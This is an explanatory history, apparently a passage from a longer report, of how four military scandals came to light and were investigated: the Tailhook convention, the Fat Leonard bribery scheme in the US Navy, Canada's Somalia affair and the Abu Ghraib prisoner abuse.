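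Garrett asked Gordon for options. Gordon's lawyers recommended interviewing senior officials, but he left this recommendation out of his reply and wrote that further investigation was "unlikely to be productive". Garrett still ordered interviews with the squadron commanders on 2 June.

In early June, Johnson then learned of an NIS document about Garrett himself. A Marine officer had told NIS agents in February that the secretary "came by" the Rhino suite, one of the rowdier rooms, but the NIS had left the interview out of its April report and put it in a supplement that stayed at its headquarters. The case agent said that she had first omitted the interview by mistake and had then judged it irrelevant to the two suspects the witness was discussing. Garrett swore that he had entered no suite and had only reached through a patio door for a beer. Several witnesses contradicted him. One of them,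 a retired captain, passed a polygraph test, which Garrett refused to take himself.

The Department of Defense Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had pressed the agent to omit the interview, or that Garrett had steered the investigation to protect himself, although the omission looks like a cover-up. The agent's explanation is believable because she, like everyone else at the NIS, was applying the rule that only assaults mattered. It does not excuse her superiors, several of whom knew about the interview. A Navy lawyer said he had briefed Williams on it in February, but Williams and Gordon both said they first heard of it in June.

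### June 1992

By then, the Senate Armed Services Committee had frozen thousands of Navy and Marine promotions. On 12 June Garrett asked the Defense Department's IG to find out why the interview was missing, and on 18 June he handed the whole matter over to the IG. The Los Angeles Times' *Top Brass, Tailhook Probers Visit Miramar* linked the IG's investigation to complaints in Congress that the NIS had botched its own investigation.

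Coughlin appeared on ABC News, in uniform, on 24 June, and Garrett resigned two days later. Her appearance probably hastened his departure, though he was already in serious trouble over the missing interview. It could not have caused the referral, which was made six days earlier, but it changed the public's understanding of the case, because until then the victims had been known only as a number in a report.

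The claim that institutions act only under outside pressure fits Tailhook better than My Lai, though some of the pressure on the Navy came from inside. Nearly eight months passed between the San Diego Union's story and the start of the effective inquiry, and the Navy spent most of that time producing reports that its own secretary would not endorse. But Pope had objected since November, and the IG's staff had identified the main gap six weeks before Coughlin went on television.

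### The second investigation

The Department of Defense Inspector General published its review of the Navy's investigation in September 1992 and concluded that the failings came from "an attempt to limit the exposure of the Navy and senior Navy officials". The acting Navy secretary, Sean O'Keefe, announced the early retirement of Williams and Gordon, who "promptly disputed the report", according to TIME's *Zero Tolerance*. The Independent reported that Davis was moving to another job. O'Keefe also put the NIS under civilian leadership, and by the end of the year it had become the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS).

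After the change, the agency was no longer led by an admiral who had to investigate other admirals. The review had offered little support for reorganisation, because it found that no particular structure would have prevented the failure or would prevent the next one. Civilian leadership did not make NCIS incorruptible, and a contractor later bribed one of its agents.

For the second investigation, more than 40 investigators travelled to naval air stations and four aircraft carriers. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Tailhook 91 Part 2* (1993) gives results that can be set beside the Navy's:

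| | Navy, April 1992 | Defense Department IG, early 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | about 2,100 | more than 2,900 |
| Assault victims identified | 26 women | 83 women and 7 men |
| Assault suspects | 3 | 23 officers |

The second team interviewed less than 50% more people than the first, so the number of interviews cannot explain the difference. It also had more full-time investigators and a much wider brief, which included indecent exposure, failures of leadership and lying to investigators. It implicated 117 officers in misconduct at the convention, only 30 of whom the Navy had already referred for possible action, and found that 51 people had made false statements. These results are hard to reconcile with the first report's judgment that the NIS's work on the assaults themselves had been "generally satisfactory". That may have been a fair description of the agents' work, since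 they persisted within the limits their superiors set, but it was generous given that the investigation had missed most of the victims.

### Few punishments

The Pentagon sent the Navy files on at least 140 officers. About 40 received fines, reprimands or other punishments without a trial, mostly for indecent exposure or false statements. No court-martial convicted anyone. The Marine Corps dropped its case against the only man charged with assaulting Coughlin after another witness described a different attacker and others gave the accused man an alibi.

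Many aviators thought the second investigation had gone too far. In the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Pilots Complain About Questions in Tailhook Inquiry*, officers said investigators had asked about their private sexual tastes. Frontline described careless interview reports and an officer who was punished even though he had not attended the convention. James Webb, a former Navy secretary, accepted that the first investigation was botched but argued in *Witch Hunt In the Navy* (1992) that innuendo was now ruining careers. Frontline's *The Navy Blues* (1996) told the story of Commander Robert Stumpf, a decorated squadron commander. A court of inquiry cleared him, but the Senate committee still gave officers like him extra scrutiny when they came up for promotion.

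Senior officers generally fared better. In October 1993 the new Navy secretary, John Dalton, announced his decisions on the 35 admirals and generals whose files the Pentagon had kept separate. The White Falcon printed his statement in *SECNAV releases Tailhook decision* (1993). Most of the officers received letters of caution, which were not formal punishments. Dalton censured three, including Dunleavy. *The Tailhook Scandals*, from the Center for Military Readiness, reports that another of the three, Rear Admiral Riley Mixson, protested that he had been directing combat operations in the Red Sea during most of the convention's planning.

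The last three prosecutions collapsed in February 1994 over Kelso's conduct. Defence lawyers argued that he could not lawfully back charges against subordinates if he had been near the same events and failed to intervene. Kelso swore that he had not visited the third floor on Saturday night, but 34 witnesses placed him there. Captain William Vest, the military judge, believed them and dismissed the cases. Vest also found that Kelso had manipulated the first investigation to hide his own involvement. That finding is harder to accept, because the Department of Defense Inspector General had concluded that Kelso received regular briefings but did not help manage the Navy's investigations.

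Kelso at first refused to quit, then announced he would retire two months early. Coughlin submitted her resignation the week of Vest's ruling. In a letter quoted in the Deseret News' *Coughlin Resigning from Navy*, she wrote that the assault "and the covert attacks on me that followed" had left her unable to serve.

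## How did the Fat Leonard bribery scheme survive Navy investigations?

Leonard Francis, a Malaysian businessman whom Navy officers called Fat Leonard, ran a company that contracted with the Navy. From 2006, the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), which the Navy had put under civilian leadership after Tailhook, opened 27 investigations into the company and closed them all. Francis escaped partly because he was bribing an NCIS agent, but the closed files also point to weak investigative work. NCIS had hardly any agents who understood fraud, and the agents it sent tended to ask the Navy's contracting office, where Francis had also bribed people, whether anything was wrong. Government investigators eventually caught him, before the press had the story.

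### Francis's business

Francis ran Glenn Defense Marine Asia, a Singapore company that supplied ships in port with tugboats, fuel, fresh water and guards, and took away their rubbish and sewage. Its main Navy customer was the Seventh Fleet, which has 60 to 70 ships in the western Pacific and Indian oceans.

The Department of Justice's *Answering Brief for the United States* (2025) describes how the company inflated its bills by submitting false quotes for subcontractors, lying about port tariffs and fuel availability, and presenting invoices from sham companies. The Navy could easily challenge a suspicious price in Singapore. It knew much less about what things should cost at Port Klang in Malaysia or Laem Chabang in Thailand, so Francis paid officers to send ships, including aircraft carriers, to these "pearl ports".

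The bribes totaled millions of dollars. The Department of Justice's *Leonard Glenn Francis Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* lists more than $500,000 in cash and hundreds of thousands of dollars each for prostitutes, travel, meals and gifts, including ornamental swords and Spanish suckling pigs. In return, officers gave Francis classified port visit schedules and details of competitors' bids, and pressed the Navy to give him contracts.

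Prosecutors put the Navy's loss at more than $20 million, but that figure covers only four years. Francis told investigators that he had been bribing officers since the early 1990s.

### Twenty-seven closed investigations

Most of what outsiders know about the failed investigations comes from NCIS files that The Washington Post obtained through a freedom-of-information request and described in *Navy repeatedly dismissed evidence ‘Fat Leonard’ was cheating fleet*. The earliest complaint in the article dates from June 2006, when David Schaus, a Navy officer in Hong Kong, reported that Francis's company had overcharged by $68,000 for pumping sewage from the aircraft carrier USS Ronald Reagan. He said the ship's supply officers knew the invoice was false but approved it to repay an old debt to the company.

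An NCIS agent obtained the invoices and verified the allegation in five days, then closed the case with a note that the findings would go to the carrier's captain, Terry Kraft. Francis's company had treated Kraft to an "extravagant" dinner during the same port visit. Kraft told the newspaper that nobody had approached him about overbilling, and that he himself had complained to his superiors about port costs. According to Inkstick, Francis had threatened Schaus, Schaus's superiors had repeatedly ordered him to drop the matter, and his colleagues shunned him after he went to NCIS.

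In 2007 the NCIS office in Manila received an anonymous letter, with documents, alleging further overcharging. Agents showed the documents to the Navy's contracting office in Singapore, which replied that the allegations were false, and the case went no further. Paul Simpkins, a supervisor in that office, later pleaded guilty to taking $350,000 from Francis. That year the Navy's inspector general also forwarded an allegation about the price of port security, but it is unclear from the file whether anyone followed it up.

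NCIS had its best evidence in 2009, when it caught the company claiming $743,368 with receipts from fuel suppliers that did not exist. The company withdrew the claim, and NCIS closed the case because the Navy had not paid it, so there was "no loss to the U.S. Government". That reasoning is hard to defend, since knowingly submitting a false claim is a crime whether or not the government pays it. A separate inquiry that December into whether the company's staff posed a security risk ended when the company declined to name its employees.

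In January 2010 Edward Hanel, a civilian lawyer at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii, drafted an ethics message that would have required personnel to submit receipts and written justifications for gifts from port contractors. Senior officers spent two and a half years revising it before approving a weaker version. Two retired officers told The Washington Post that admirals friendly with Leonard Francis had blocked the original.

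Meanwhile, a team of logistics officers tried to make cheating harder. They had ships install meters to measure how much sewage the company pumped, and refuelled more ships at sea from Navy tankers. The team estimated that it saved $30 million over three years. It also gave NCIS what one member called "a bunch of fake invoices", but little came of it. The members realised that somebody was telling Francis about their work, but they didn't know the informant was a Seventh Fleet operations officer with whom they were sharing their discussions.

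Downey (2026), in *2 Hawaiʻi Civilians Exposed Historic Navy Scandal*, credits Hanel and Jim Maus, a civilian supply specialist at Pearl Harbor, with exposing Francis. The Navy never officially thanked either of them. This may give two people too much credit for a large investigation, but Downey is right that the first serious resistance to Francis came from the Navy's own employees.

NCIS officials blamed their failure mainly on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The agency had 140 agents working on economic crime before the attacks but only eight by 2002, because it had moved the rest to counterterrorism. It had no fraud specialist in Asia until 2008. Nobody was responsible for reviewing the complaints together, so each one looked like a billing dispute. John Hogan, a senior NCIS official, asked what agents were supposed to do when contracting officials told them they saw no problem, but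 the agents could have checked with someone outside the office that managed the contracts.

### Beliveau and the trap

According to a Department of Justice charging document (2013), John Beliveau, a supervisory special agent at NCIS, searched the agency's internal system for reports on Francis and sent them to him in exchange for cash, travel and prostitutes. He passed on hundreds of pages and advised Francis on how to thwart the investigations. According to a Department of Defense release, the files identified cooperating witnesses and described their testimony. They also showed which bills had aroused suspicion, which email accounts investigators had obtained and the investigators' planned next steps.

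In 2012, NCIS recognised that one of its own agents had compromised it. It assigned a small team to start a new investigation, and the team recruited about half a dozen supply officers and Pacific Fleet staff, who had to sign agreements not to discuss the work with anyone else in the Navy. Detectives from the Defense Department inspector general's office and the department's contract auditors also worked on the case.

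The investigators then used the leak to mislead Francis. In the summer of 2013 they planted reports in the NCIS files stating that several investigations were closing for lack of evidence. In July Francis texted an employee the "good news" that the Thailand and Korea cases were over. Two months later he flew to San Diego, expecting to discuss new contracts with two admirals, and on 16 September agents arrested him in his hotel suite.

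The investigators were also lucky. One of Francis's informants had repeatedly told him to delete his emails, which included years of messages to the officers he was bribing. The Justice Department sent Google a warrant for the emails only a few days before he finally tried to delete them. A prosecutor later told a court that if the warrant had been a couple of days late, Francis would still have been working for the Navy.

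### What the leak explains

Beliveau's leaks help to explain how Francis stayed ahead of investigators who were already pursuing him. Ray Mabus, then the Navy secretary, said that the Navy had investigated the company more aggressively from 2010 but needed three more years because Francis had bribed so many people. The leaks explain much less about the earlier closures, which could have happened without a corrupt agent. In 2006 an agent confirmed a fraud but dropped the case, and in 2009 NCIS decided that a false bill did not matter if nobody had paid it. It is unclear how many of the other cases Beliveau ruined, because NCIS withheld ten of the 27 files and heavily redacted the rest.

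Another possible explanation is that investigators were reluctant to question senior officers, a problem that had spoiled the Tailhook investigation in 1991–92. Most of the evidence for this in the Francis case concerns officers outside NCIS. Admirals accepted Francis's dinners and, if the two retired officers are right, stalled the rule that would have made their subordinates account for such gifts. NCIS agents closed cases for reasons that included contracting officials' denials and the lack of any financial loss, and The Washington Post's account of the files mentions no decision to spare an admiral.

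Francis's ties to senior officers probably still protected him indirectly, because a supply officer who doubted one of his invoices was doubting a man who dined with admirals. Dan Grazier of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Boise State Public Radio (2022) that hundreds of officers had seen Francis's hospitality and that it became "kind of the way business was done". Karen Lochli, who led the NCIS division for economic crimes, agreed that his friendships with senior officers had made him successful.

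### What the press added

Craig Whitlock, the Washington Post reporter who did most to publicise the scandal, recalled in IRE's *Battling the U.S. Navy* (2025) that he learned of it from a short Associated Press item about charges against a Navy officer and an NCIS agent. When he asked an officer he trusted about the contractor, the officer replied that everybody in the Navy knew Fat Leonard. Whitlock's first front-page article appeared in October 2013, after Francis's arrest.

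Over the next five years, Whitlock wrote about 50 articles. The Navy fought his requests for records and eventually told him in writing that it would stop answering them. Sources then gave him the federal agents' confidential case files, which included notes from more than 300 hours of interviews with Francis. The criminal charges had described individual bribes, but Whitlock could show how much of the Navy's leadership had socialized with Francis. A retired captain told him about repeatedly warning superiors that Francis would damage the Navy more than the Tailhook scandal had. A former chief of naval operations had said for the 2013 article that it was "unheard of" for Navy officers to be arrested for bribery. Years later, Whitlock learned that Francis had entertained this admiral and attended his retirement ceremony as a VIP guest.

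The press also examined how the Navy disciplined officers whom prosecutors did not charge. Kraft and two other admirals were censured in 2015 and had to retire, but Task & Purpose reported that some people who had accepted gifts and $750-a-person dinners got only a private talking-to. The Navy replied that prosecutors had declined these cases, usually because the evidence or the law did not support a criminal charge.

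According to Downey's *‘Fat Leonard’ Corrupted The Navy. Will Trump Pardon Him?* (2026), more than 60 admirals were interviewed or investigated and one was convicted. Those numbers alone cannot show whether the Navy protected its admirals, because investigators looked at so many people. Mabus told USNI News (2019) that almost anyone who had held a senior post in the Pacific was under suspicion until cleared, which "really hamstrung the Navy in terms of promotions". Admirals therefore received far more scrutiny than after Tailhook, even though few were punished.

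### The prosecutions

Francis began cooperating within weeks of his arrest. He met agents and prosecutors more than 50 times over five years and gave them information about hundreds of people, from petty officers to admirals. According to the Justice Department, the investigation led to federal charges against 34 defendants and misconduct referrals for more than 600 people. Beliveau received 12 years in prison. Captain Daniel Dusek, who traded classified information for prostitutes and luxuries, received 46 months (Department of Justice, *Highest-Ranking Navy Official Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*, 2016). An officer awaiting promotion to captain received 78 months for selling secrets, including ship schedules.

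While Francis awaited sentencing, a judge moved him from jail to house arrest in December 2017 because of his health. On about 4 September 2022, a few weeks before his sentencing, he cut off his GPS monitor and fled through Mexico and Cuba to Venezuela. Venezuela imprisoned him, then returned him in a prisoner exchange in December 2023. In November 2024 Judge Janis Sammartino sentenced him to 15 years, ordered him to pay the Navy $20 million in restitution and forfeit another $35 million, and fined his company $36 million.

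Prosecutors had recommended less than 12 years for Francis because of his help. He appealed, arguing partly that his co-defendants had received much shorter sentences. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Leonard Glenn Francis* (2025) rejected the comparison because he was the scheme's "mastermind" and had fled. His sentence runs until March 2031, but he recently told Whitlock he plans to ask President Trump for a pardon.

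Some of the cases against officers went badly for the government. In 2022 a jury convicted four Seventh Fleet officers but could not agree on a fifth, Rear Admiral Bruce Loveless, and prosecutors later dropped his case. According to inewsource (2025), the lead prosecutor, Mark Pletcher, told jurors that one defendant had sex with a prostitute at a party in 2008, although the woman had denied this to federal agents before the trial. The agents asked Pletcher several times how to write up her denial, but he put them off, so the defence did not receive a report of it until six weeks after she made it. Judge Sammartino called this "flagrant misconduct" but refused to throw out the case.

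Defence lawyers then alleged, among other things, that prosecutors had concealed a key agent's inaccurate statements in another Navy corruption case. A new team of prosecutors reviewed the trial and cited "serious issues" without specifying them. In 2023 the team gave up the four guilty verdicts and accepted misdemeanour convictions instead. According to Downey, about a dozen defendants have now received more lenient outcomes.

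The misconduct damaged the prosecutions more than the evidence of bribery, much of which came from Francis's emails and from officers who admitted taking his money. One of them, Captain David Haas, still says he was guilty. After serving 30 months, he asked Sammartino to reopen his case and make the Justice Department disclose whether it had followed her instruction to check the earlier convictions for similar problems. She refused both requests. A former prosecutor from the same office said it would be wrong to assume no review took place, but the court file contains no record of one.

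## How did two killings in Somalia become a national scandal in Canada?

In March 1993, soldiers of the Canadian Airborne Regiment killed two Somalis, twelve days apart. One was a teenager they tortured in custody. The regiment reported his death within a day and asked for military police before any Canadian newspaper had the story. The other was a man they shot as he ran away. The officer who investigated that shooting worked for the commander whose orders were in question, and military police did not begin work on the case for six weeks. The killings became a four-year scandal largely because of what officials did with the reports and documents.

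The regiment, a battalion-sized paratroop unit, had arrived in December 1992 with an American-led force protecting food deliveries during a civil war and famine. It camped at Belet Huen, where people slipped in at night to steal food and equipment. Only the chief of the defence staff, Canada's top officer, could change the rules on when soldiers could shoot. But *Crisis to Catalyst* (Strickland, 2024) recounts that the regiment's commander, Lieutenant-Colonel Carol Mathieu, changed them himself on 28 January. He told his officers that soldiers could use deadly force against Somalis, armed or not, who were inside the Canadian compounds or making off with Canadian equipment. Mathieu later described this as a clarification of the rules.

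### The shooting of Achmed Aruush

On 4 March Captain Michel Rainville took seven soldiers to guard the engineers' compound. According to the Somalia Commission of Inquiry, a public inquiry the government later set up, Rainville turned down an offer of floodlights and had food and water left where passers-by could see them. He called this a deception plan, but several soldiers called it bait. A sergeant who watched the preparations told his men that somebody was going to die that night.

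At about 8 p.m. two men walked along the perimeter wire, looking in and pointing. Their only weapon was a ritual knife. Something frightened them and they ran. Rainville shouted to his men to "get them", and after warning shots they wounded one man with a shotgun. Two other soldiers shot the second man, Achmed Aruush, who fell, apparently tried to get up, and died when they fired again. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Somalia Affair* says the men had broken through the fence and grabbed the food. Strickland, who relies on the inquiry's findings, writes that they never got close to the food.

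Major Barry Armstrong, the regiment's surgeon, examined the body that night. He concluded that somebody had shot Aruush in the back and then "dispatched" him with two shots to the head and neck, probably as he lay wounded. The body went to the local hospital without an autopsy, and then to the family. A few hours later Armstrong telephoned the Canadian headquarters in Mogadishu. He testified that he told the duty officer it was murder. The officer's log included the medical assessment but not the word "murder".

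Mathieu had already told Rainville that he had done a good job, but officers in Ottawa were alarmed that soldiers had shot two fleeing men in the back. Mathieu therefore ordered a command investigation and gave it to his own intelligence officer, Captain Paul Hope, who had never conducted one and had to look up the procedure. To investigate properly, Hope would have had to judge Mathieu's version of the shooting rules, which Mathieu withdrew on 8 March, during the investigation. Hope submitted a report on 7 March, and his superiors told him to delete parts of it and add others. When he went back to the soldiers with more questions, Mathieu came by and told them they had done nothing wrong.

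Colonel Serge Labbé commanded all the Canadian forces in Somalia. On 14 March, his legal officer told him that Rainville might have set a trap and recommended a more thorough investigation. Labbé saw no criminal intent. The report he faxed to Ottawa on 23 March did not include Armstrong's statement.

The head of the military police had a team vaccinated and ready to leave on 5 March, but it had to wait because Vice-Admiral Larry Murray, the deputy chief of the defence staff, wanted to read Labbé's report first. Murray testified that nobody had told him about the bait and that he did not learn of Armstrong's allegation until later.

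Officials had a political reason to avoid trouble, because Kim Campbell, the defence minister, was expected to run for the leadership of the governing Conservatives, and so for prime minister. On 1 March her deputy minister, Robert Fowler, had reminded officials to use "extreme sensitivity" in public statements. A week later, Admiral John Anderson, the chief of the defence staff, reportedly told officers at Belet Huen that he did not want "to make any waves" because of her campaign. These remarks show a motive for keeping quiet, but they do not prove that anybody held back the police for that reason.

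Armstrong eventually bypassed his superiors on 14 April, while on leave in Nairobi, by pushing a note under the door of a military lawyer who had come with the police team investigating the torture case. That evening he told one of the investigators that Aruush had been murdered. On the same day in Ottawa, a legal review of Labbé's report called for an immediate police investigation, and the order went out on 15 April.

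By the time a pathologist, James Ferris, examined Aruush's body on 2 May, little was left but bones. Ferris found the cause of death generally consistent with the soldiers' accounts, but he could not assess the abdominal tissue on which Armstrong had partly relied, and he conceded that Armstrong might be right about it. Strickland overstates Ferris's findings in writing that he refuted Armstrong. The inquiry could neither endorse the execution theory nor rule it out.

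The military police complained that the delay had destroyed physical evidence and given witnesses more chance to collude. They still concluded that the shooting would have broken the rules even if the soldiers had been right about the threat. Courts-martial acquitted Rainville once and Mathieu twice.

### The death of Shidane Arone

On the morning of 16 March, Major Anthony Seward, who commanded one of the regiment's companies, told his subordinates that they could abuse intruders when they captured them. Two sergeants kept the order from their men, and one of them threatened to jail any soldier who touched a prisoner. Another sergeant, Mark Boland, mentioned the order to Master Corporal Clayton Matchee.

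That evening a patrol caught Shidane Arone, an unarmed 16-year-old, in an abandoned American compound next door. Matchee spent much of the next three hours beating him and burning him with cigarettes. Private Kyle Brown joined in some of the violence and took photographs. The bunker was 84 feet from the command post. A corporal told the duty sergeant there that the prisoner was getting a beating, but the sergeant did not go to stop it. Soldiers in a tower more than 200 feet away heard screams. Arone was dead soon after midnight.

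Two master corporals reported the beating to Mathieu in the morning, and the regiment notified Ottawa that a prisoner had died. On 18 March Brown confessed to Seward. By Strickland's account, the regiment then reported evidence of a crime and asked for military police and lawyers. Ottawa ordered a team to Somalia the next day, and it reached Nairobi on 23 March. The Somalia Commission of Inquiry still thought the response was slow, because Seward had known within about an hour of the death that the injuries were suspicious. But it was far quicker than the response to Aruush's death. Brown's confession probably helped, and nobody could explain the fatal beating of a prisoner as a dispute over the shooting rules.

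The coalition's press office in Somalia issued a release about the case on 18 March, but Canadian headquarters issued nothing. Canada's national media ignored or missed the release, much as American newspapers had overlooked the notice of Lieutenant Calley's murder charge in 1969.

On 19 March a guard found Matchee hanging by a bootlace in the bunker where he was under arrest. Jim Day, a reporter from the Pembroke Observer, a small daily near the regiment's home base in Ontario, happened to be visiting the camp. He saw medical staff rushing Matchee past on a stretcher and asked what had happened. Day recalled in Maclean's' *Somalia Inquiry's Damning Report* (1997) that they were "very abrupt and defensive". In a short briefing, Mathieu told the visitors little more than that the man had been in custody. Day wrote about what he had seen, and other journalists began asking questions. Defence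 headquarters gave them information on 30 March, two weeks after Arone died.

Day therefore deserves credit for making the case public, but he did not start the investigation. Even without him, the charges in May would probably have revealed at least part of the story.

The minister's office seems to have known little more than the public. In *The Somalia Affair*, published in Humanist Perspectives, John Dixon, one of Campbell's advisers, quotes a secret briefing note of 17 March that described the death as "perplexing" because a medical officer had found only two bruises. Dixon writes that he and a colleague learned of the torture on 31 March, after repeated requests for information. He admits to "myopic animus", and a military lawyer claimed in a 1994 memo that Campbell's office had the details five days earlier than she said. The briefing note matters more than the disputed dates. If Dixon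 quotes it correctly, somebody between the bunker and the minister had reported a fatal beating as two bruises, and no inquiry established who.

### Altered documents and two videotapes

On 22 April the Canadian Press news agency published a letter in which Armstrong told his wife that soldiers had "shot two Somalis in the back". Strickland dates the order for a police investigation of the shooting to this point, but the inquiry's chronology dates it a week earlier, so the letter's publication cannot have prompted it. Publicity may still have helped, since the torture case had by then been in the news for about three weeks. That case also contributed more directly, because it had brought to Nairobi the investigators in whom Armstrong confided.

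Campbell announced a military board of inquiry the same day. It met in private and could not examine either killing while the police were investigating. In July, the board reported that discipline in Somalia had been very good apart from the incidents under investigation. Anderson called those incidents isolated, but journalists did not believe him.

In October 1993 Michael McAuliffe, a CBC radio reporter, asked the defence department for its "Responses to Queries", the notes that press officers used to answer journalists. Public affairs staff removed sensitive information and gave him the altered versions. They later released the same versions under the Access to Information Act, as if they were the originals. The department also renamed the documents, so that it could tell anyone who asked for "Responses to Queries" that none existed.

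Strickland says Major-General Jean Boyle, who ran the department's working group on Somalia, decided to alter the documents. In 1994 Boyle warned the chief of the defence staff that there had been "direct attempts to cover up facts" about the shooting. He also wrote that the torture case revealed "a blatant attempt at the officer level" to do the same, and that the trials would probably make this public.

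The trials kept the story in the news. A court-martial sentenced Brown to five years for manslaughter and torture. Matchee had suffered brain damage and was unfit for trial. Seward at first received only a reprimand, but an appeal court replaced it with three months in prison and dismissal. Many soldiers and civilians concluded that higher rank meant lighter punishment. In November 1994 a judge's publication ban on the photographs of Arone ended, and within weeks David Collenette, defence minister in the new Liberal government, promised a public inquiry.

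Two videotapes did more damage in January 1995. Scott Taylor, a journalist and former soldier, had obtained a tape that members of the regiment made in Somalia. Brown appeared quiet on it while his comrades boasted, and Taylor thought it would show that the Army had treated Brown unfairly. When the CBC broadcast extracts on 15 January, viewers instead noticed the racist and violent remarks. A second tape emerged three days later, showing an initiation at which drunken soldiers vomited and urinated on one another. Neither tape was evidence about the killings, but Collenette announced on 24 January that he would disband the regiment, against the advice of the chief of the defence staff. The regiment held its last parade on 5 March.

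### What the public inquiry never heard

The government set up the Somalia Commission of Inquiry on 20 March 1995 under Judge Gilles Létourneau. The commission could compel testimony, and 116 witnesses testified on television. For documents, it depended on a team within the defence department that reported to Boyle. The team first estimated about 7,000 relevant documents, but had handed over some 150,000 by the end of 1996. Important logs were missing. The national operations centre's computer logs had blank and duplicate entries, and a military investigation could not determine whether the cause was tampering or incompetence.

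The commissioners suspended their hearings on Somalia in April 1996 and spent more than four months on the documents. Boyle, who had become chief of the defence staff, admitted that he and his staff had tried to mislead the media but blamed his subordinates. He resigned in October. The Somalia Commission of Inquiry's *Dishonoured Legacy* (1997) described a "wall of silence" on some issues and said that some witnesses, including officers and senior civil servants, had evaded questions or lied. It judged Hope's investigation of the shooting part of a cover-up meant to avoid bad publicity.

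The inquiry had asked for time until the end of 1997, but on 10 January that year Doug Young, Collenette's successor, told it to end its hearings by 31 March and report by 30 June. The government cited the cost and military reforms that it said could not wait. Young said every Canadian already knew "who pulled the trigger". But the commissioners were still working their way up the chain of command. The Independent had reported new evidence that the chief of the defence staff and the department's top civilian might have directed an attempted cover-up. Dixon, who wanted to testify, took the government to court and won a ruling that it had acted unlawfully. The cabinet responded by narrowing what the inquiry had to cover.

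As a result, the inquiry heard no evidence about Arone's death and had to rely on the courts-martial for its account. It also could not determine what the most senior people at headquarters had known about either killing or whether they had concealed it.

Strickland offers a less sinister explanation for much of the suspicion, arguing that it grew out of shoddy reporting up the chain of command, the delay in sending police, and headquarters' failure to tell Canadians about Arone until journalists asked. This fits the regiment's conduct after Arone's death fairly well, since officers who wanted to bury the case would probably not have asked for detectives within two days, but it does not explain the two bruises in the minister's briefing note. The explanation works less well for Aruush, because Hope's superiors had him cut his report and Labbé left out the surgeon's statement. Strickland himself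 treats the altering of McAuliffe's documents as deliberate.

Defence Minister Art Eggleton rejected the inquiry's July 1997 report and told journalists there was "no evidence of a conspiracy". Earlier that year, according to Maclean's, Liberal senators had blocked a Conservative attempt to hold hearings on Arone's death.

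## What did photographs do at Abu Ghraib that reports had not done?

In the last three months of 2003, American soldiers guarding Abu Ghraib prison, 20 miles west of Baghdad, beat and sexually humiliated Iraqi detainees and photographed much of the abuse. Former prisoners, human rights groups, the Red Cross, a news agency and several soldiers all warned of ill-treatment by the end of the year, but the abuse continued. In January 2004, another soldier gave a disc of the photographs to Army detectives, who opened an investigation the next day.

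The photographs turned the abuse into a worldwide scandal when CBS broadcast them in April 2004. It is less clear whether the Army would have investigated without them. In 2003 its detectives had already built a case against guards from the same battalion, apparently without any pictures.

### Warnings without pictures

The first complaints came from Iraqis the Americans had just released. According to *A Scandal Breaks*, Amnesty International reported in July 2003 that former prisoners had described extreme heat and too little water at Abu Ghraib. Amnesty also complained that detainees had to wear hoods for long periods, go without sleep and hold painful positions for hours.

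Red Cross delegates had much better access. The ICRC (International Committee of the Red Cross) made 29 visits to 14 places of detention in Iraq between March and October 2003, interviewed prisoners privately and gave the coalition working papers on its findings. It keeps such findings confidential because governments might otherwise stop admitting its delegates. The Irish Times' *Abuse of Iraqi prisoners 'systematic'* reported that delegates at Abu Ghraib in October saw for themselves detainees "completely naked in totally empty concrete cells".

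When the delegates asked for an explanation, the authorities said this was "part of the process". The Red Cross complained in writing in November. Military officials replied that many of the prisoners were not entitled to the full protection of the Geneva Conventions, and that future inspections would need an appointment. The Center for Public Integrity, which published documents from the Army's later investigation, found that during a second visit an intelligence officer had persuaded the inspectors to interview detainees in a central place. Several other detainees stayed hidden in interrogation cells.

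The press also had part of the story. Charles Hanley of the Associated Press spent weeks finding former detainees, and on 1 November he reported half a dozen matching accounts of beatings and other punishments at three camps, including Abu Ghraib. He had sent the American command detailed questions in October and got no answer. Few newspapers used the article. In *Missed Signals* (Ricchiardi, 2004), Hanley suggested that some editors were reluctant to publish such charges from non-American sources, and that the article was inconveniently long. Carlotta Gall's earlier report on killings of detainees in Afghanistan had also drawn little interest. She said in CJR's *Failures of Imagination* that there was "no great urge to follow up".

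Some of the warnings came from inside the prison. Specialist Matthew Wisdom saw guards hitting hooded prisoners whom they had thrown into a pile, and told his superiors. Army CID later established that another soldier, who was there the night guards abused seven suspected rioters, had immediately reported it to his chain of command. Major Michael Sheridan walked in on the interrogation of a naked man and told the commanders of the guards' company and battalion. Soldiers who screened detainees for release wrote down accounts of electric shocks and beatings. They sent their reports to Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, who commanded the military police brigade, but it is unclear whether anyone read them.

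Others saw the abuse and kept quiet. Staff Sergeant Reuben Layton, a medic, watched a guard beat a prisoner's wounded legs but did not report it, because he knew military intelligence was involved in some of the incidents and thought they were authorized. Sergeant Javal Davis, who later became a suspect, said he had assumed "someone would have said something" if the guards were breaking the rules. According to the ACLU's *Records related to the Taguba Report*, an Air Force psychiatrist concluded that the abuse was common knowledge among soldiers at the prison.

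The Army sent Major General Donald Ryder, its top police officer, to tour Iraq's prisons from 13 October to 6 November, while guards at Abu Ghraib were abusing prisoners. He found overcrowding and poor training, but no military police unit that was deliberately mistreating anyone. He was assigned to assess the prison system as a whole, which may explain why he missed the abuse in one cellblock.

### Why did detectives act on Darby's disc?

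Specialist Joseph Darby belonged to the 372nd Military Police Company, an Army Reserve unit from Cumberland, Maryland, but he worked in an office rather than in the cells. In CBS News' *Exposing The Truth Of Abu Ghraib* (2006), he recalled asking Corporal Charles Graner, the unit's keenest photographer, for scenic pictures to send home. Graner gave him two discs, which held views of Iraq but also a picture of naked men stacked in a pyramid. Darby laughed because he thought they were American soldiers fooling about. The next picture showed Graner and another guard standing behind the pyramid, and Darby realised that the men were prisoners.

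Darby copied the pictures to a disc, put it in an envelope with an anonymous letter and took it to the CID, the Army's detectives, saying that somebody had left it in his office. An investigator came to see him within 45 minutes and got the true story by promising to keep his name secret. The CID logged the report at 10:15 p.m. on 13 January 2004. The next day suspects gave agents sworn statements, at least one of them false. On 17 January Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, the senior American commander in Iraq, admonished Karpinski in writing. The guards' company and battalion commanders were suspended the same day.

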